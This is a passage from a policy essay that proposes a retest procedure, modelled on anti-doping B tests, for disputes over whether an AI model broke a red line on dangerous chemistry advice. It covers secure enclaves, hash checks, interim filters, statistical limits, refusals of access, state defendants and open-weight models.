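The engineer might also affect the testers just by being there. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company's staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, and testers could easily do the same in front of a company they hope to work with again.

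The weakest claim is that the company will accept the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people accept decisions if they have a say, receive neutral and respectful treatment, and get explanations they can understand. A company facing a large fine may care less about such treatment than a person does, and its lawyers may have a duty to contest the result anyway. Floyd Landis sent an expert to watch his B test and then fought the result through two sets of hearings.

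A retest with the company's engineer present would be useful even if the company never accepted the result. Once its engineer has checked the hashes and signed, the company will find it hard to argue later that the tester used the wrong model, and customers and other governments may be more willing to believe the result.

The company's people should have a right to inspect the set-up, rehearse, watch the checks and see the settings throughout the run. They could do most of this by video, which would suit a small company on another continent. Remote viewing carries risks such as stolen passwords and secret recordings, so the feed should show only settings and error messages. Someone from the company should still attend in person when the tester checks the hashes and the hardware, because a camera can miss what is plugged into the back of a machine.

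### Keeping secrets from both sides

The company doesn't want the tester to copy its weights, and the tester doesn't want the company to learn the requests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect both. The method uses a secure enclave, which is hardware whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Both sides check a signed hash of the software inside the enclave. The company then uploads its encrypted model, the tester uploads the encrypted requests, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. It sends out the agreed results and shuts down.

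In a trial published in November 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, handled the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's institute supplied a separate secret set.

This shows that the idea works with a real commercial model, but the trial relied on trust that the two sides in a dispute might not have. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computer, and signed and verified the report on what was running. Parts of its code were proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead, but an accuser who suspected the company of cheating probably wouldn't, so a retest should use a computer that belongs to neither side. The model also ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need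 many linked machines, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could give similar protection.

An enclave that hid everything from the engineer would also hide the fact that the filter was missing. In Trask and colleagues' method, each side first uploads a mock version of its model or questions, which the other side can use to develop its code. The rehearsal for a retest could work the same way, with harmless requests in the same format as the real ones. Trask and colleagues also found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing, which is a good reason to settle standard terms before anyone makes an accusation.

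The company's outside expert still has to read the real requests to judge whether they were fair. Drawing 3,000 times with replacement from a pool of 5,000 uses about 2,260 different requests, so one leak could spoil nearly half the pool. The expert promises not to disclose the requests, and the company gets them only after the tester has retired them, perhaps a year later. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether someone has trained a model on the test, which makes a leak riskier to exploit but doesn't prevent one.

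The answers are more dangerous than the requests, because if the accusation is right, the retest will produce dozens of usable pieces of advice on making a nerve agent. The answers stay in a secure processing environment, and only the chemists and the company's expert need to read them. The engineer, the witness and the lawyers can work with hashes, scores and short descriptions. The tribunal should start with the chemists' reasons, since each extra reader of the answers adds some risk. It may then have to read a few disputed answers behind closed doors.

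### The day of the test

The depositary delivers the encrypted copy, and the company, the regulator or the depositary supplies the key shares needed to open it. The tester recalculates the hash of every file while the company's people and the witness watch. They sign if the hashes match the published commitment. If any hash doesn't match, the test stops until someone explains why. If the company's people refuse to sign for any other reason, for instance because they think the requests are unfair, the witness records the objection and the test goes ahead.

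When the last attempt finishes, the tester hashes all the answers and gives everyone the hash, so nobody can swap an answer unnoticed while the chemists are reading. The people present then sign again to confirm what they saw. A mistake at this stage does less harm than a badly resealed bottle, because the depositary still has the original copy untouched and the tester can repeat the whole test if the tribunal orders it.

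WADA says a laboratory should supply its documentation package within 15 days of a request. The laboratory sends it only to the organisation or to WADA, not directly to the athlete. In an AI case, the regulator and the company's expert should get the same records on the same day, including the rehearsals, the discarded attempts and the chemists' individual verdicts. The company then has a fixed time to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies this opportunity and, where appropriate, including their responses in the final record. A correction might change a score, but it shouldn't change the limits of 20 and 40.

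### Restrictions while the case is open

All this might take a month, and the service may be giving people dangerous advice in the meantime. Suppose users seeking such advice make 200 attempts a day, each as determined as the test requests. If 2.4% of the attempts succeeded, those users would get 144 forbidden answers in 30 days. A temporary filter that blocked 90% of those answers would cut that to about 14. It would also block some legitimate questions from chemistry students and farmers, but the company could remove it in minutes if the accusation proved wrong.

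A suspended athlete can't compete at all, but a regulator can restrict a hosted model on one subject and leave the rest of the service running. It should start with that and shut the whole service only if a narrower measure won't work. The restriction should have an end date, or the regulator would have little reason to hurry.

The filter applies only to the live service, so it doesn't affect the retest of the sealed copy. The company can therefore repair its product at once without destroying the evidence. It also can't use the repaired product to argue that the fault never existed.

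### Confirmed, unconfirmed and inconclusive

Suppose the chemists find 66 forbidden answers in the 3,000 attempts, a rate of 2.2%. This confirms the finding, and the regulator may treat the breach as proved. The company can still argue that the tester departed from the protocol in a way that could reasonably have produced the result, and the regulator would then have to prove that the departure didn't produce it. The company can also challenge the method by showing that the pool contains too many unrealistic requests, much as Andrus Veerpalu challenged the growth hormone limits. If these arguments fail, the tribunal decides on the penalty, and the restriction stays until a new configuration passes the same test.

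If the model gives only 12 forbidden answers in the retest, a rate of 0.4%, the finding is **unconfirmed**. The charge fails, the restriction ends that day, and the regulator pays for the retest. The company may say that the model's rate in the retest was below the limit, but not that the model never gives forbidden answers, because it gave 12.

Someone also has to explain the original 24 answers out of 1,000. A model with a true rate of 1% would give that many only about once in 9,000 tests of this size, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The regulator's testers may have scored the answers wrongly, or the live service may have had a fault that the sealed copy lacks. The testers could have seven days to report the cause, as in sport. If the fault was in the live service, the regulator may bring a new charge based on the receipts and server records.

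With 31 forbidden answers, a rate of just over 1%, the result is inconclusive. The regulator hasn't proved the charge and can't impose a penalty, but the company can't claim the retest cleared it. The regulator may order one larger test within 30 days, with new limits that both sides know beforehand, and the restriction continues until then. If the regulator doesn't order one, or the larger test is also inconclusive, the charge and the restriction end.

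One more test is enough because the number of attempts needed rises quickly as the true rate nears the limit. If the true rate is 1.2%, it takes about 16,000 attempts to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 1%. The chemists would have five times as much to read, and the regulator would learn only that the model was slightly over the limit. Testing the company's next model would probably be more useful.

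If the red line forbade even one such answer, a single authentic receipt could prove the breach, and the retest would matter mainly for the penalty.

### If the developer refuses access

Anti-doping rules distinguish between an athlete who declines the B test and one who refuses to give a sample, and the same distinction works for AI companies. A company may decline a retest or choose not to attend, and nobody should hold either choice against the company. The regulator can then rely on its original evidence or have the retest done in front of a witness.

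Refusing to hand over the configuration, the logs or a share of the key is different, because it can prevent anyone from checking the accusation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that there be a fair way to settle disagreements. In a red-line case, the company should have to give its reasons in writing within three days. An arbitrator then has a week to decide whether the reasons are adequate and whether a different site, a smaller team or an enclave would solve the problem. A company that still refuses commits a separate breach, and the tribunal may count the refusal as evidence on the original charge.

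How much a refusal should count against a company depends on how often innocent companies refuse, and why. Suppose that half of accused companies are guilty, and that 60% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent refuse access, the innocent mostly because they fear losing their weights. A company that refuses is then guilty 75% of the time, which is probably not enough for comfortable satisfaction. If enclaves protected the weights so well that only 5% of innocent companies refused, the figure would be 92%. Better protection for the company's secrets therefore makes a refusal more incriminating. In either case the regulator should still need credible evidence of its own, or it could accuse companies at random and convict those that refused in order to protect their privacy.

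With a copy already in escrow, this rule matters mostly for logs. It matters more for companies that never deposited a copy.

### When the accused is a state

A company has to obey a regulator, but a state accused of crossing a red line may have no authority above it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site testing the best option for security but currently unfeasible, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA and governments may regard foreign testers as spies or intruders on their sovereignty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead, but satellites can't show how a model answers questions about nerve agents.

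States would have to accept the procedure by treaty before any dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites a possible precedent for access in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state request a challenge inspection anywhere on another state's territory to resolve questions about compliance. A treaty on retests would also have to name the testers, since the accuser and the accused might otherwise reject every candidate between them.

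No state is likely to leave the weights of a military model with a foreign depositary. It might agree to keep a copy in a room in its own data centre with two locks, one for its officials and one for the inspectors, so that neither could reach the copy alone. The accuser would have to worry about hidden entrances, given what happened at Sochi, so inspectors would need to examine the room before the copy went in and monitor the room afterwards.

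The enclave is also less convincing between states. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against the user, but China might doubt this if both were American. The accused state will probably insist on using its own machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could pick the machines for the test at random from a large batch and take some of the others apart. If the state had rigged one machine in ten, inspectors who examined 20 would find at least one rigged machine about 88% of the time. This works only if they can recognise a rigged chip, which may be very difficult.

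If the accused developer is a state, a confirmed result can't lead to a fine unless the treaty provides for one. It could allow the other members to take measures they agreed on beforehand, such as stopping chip sales. Refusing the retest would also be weaker evidence of a breach than it is for a company, because even an innocent state has military secrets to protect. The other members should first offer a narrower test at a site the state accepts, and treat the refusal as a breach only if the state rejects that too. No one can force a state to put a temporary filter on its own model. The most other countries could do quickly is block access to any service that uses the model.

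### When the weights are public

If the developer has published the model's weights, the retest needs no depositary or enclave to protect them. Any competent laboratory can repeat the work, so the choice of tester matters less. The requests and answers still need protection, because other developers could train on them.

The accused may be harder to identify when a model's weights are public. If a company runs the model as a service, that company is the accused and has to supply the rest of the configuration. If the charge is that the developer should never have released the model, the developer is the accused, and the tester uses the weights as published. If someone has removed the safety training and anonymously posted the modified model online, there may be nobody to notify.

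The regulator could then publish the notice and give anyone with a serious interest ten days to respond. It should also appoint an engineer to inspect the set-up and argue that the test is wrong, as the developer's engineer would have done. The witness can't also do this job, because a witness who argues for one side is no longer neutral.

A confirmed result would have less effect for a model that people can download than for a hosted one. The regulator could penalise the developer for the release, order companies to stop offering the model and order websites to remove it, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. A temporary restriction wouldn't affect those copies either, so any delay does more harm and there is more reason to test such a model before its release.
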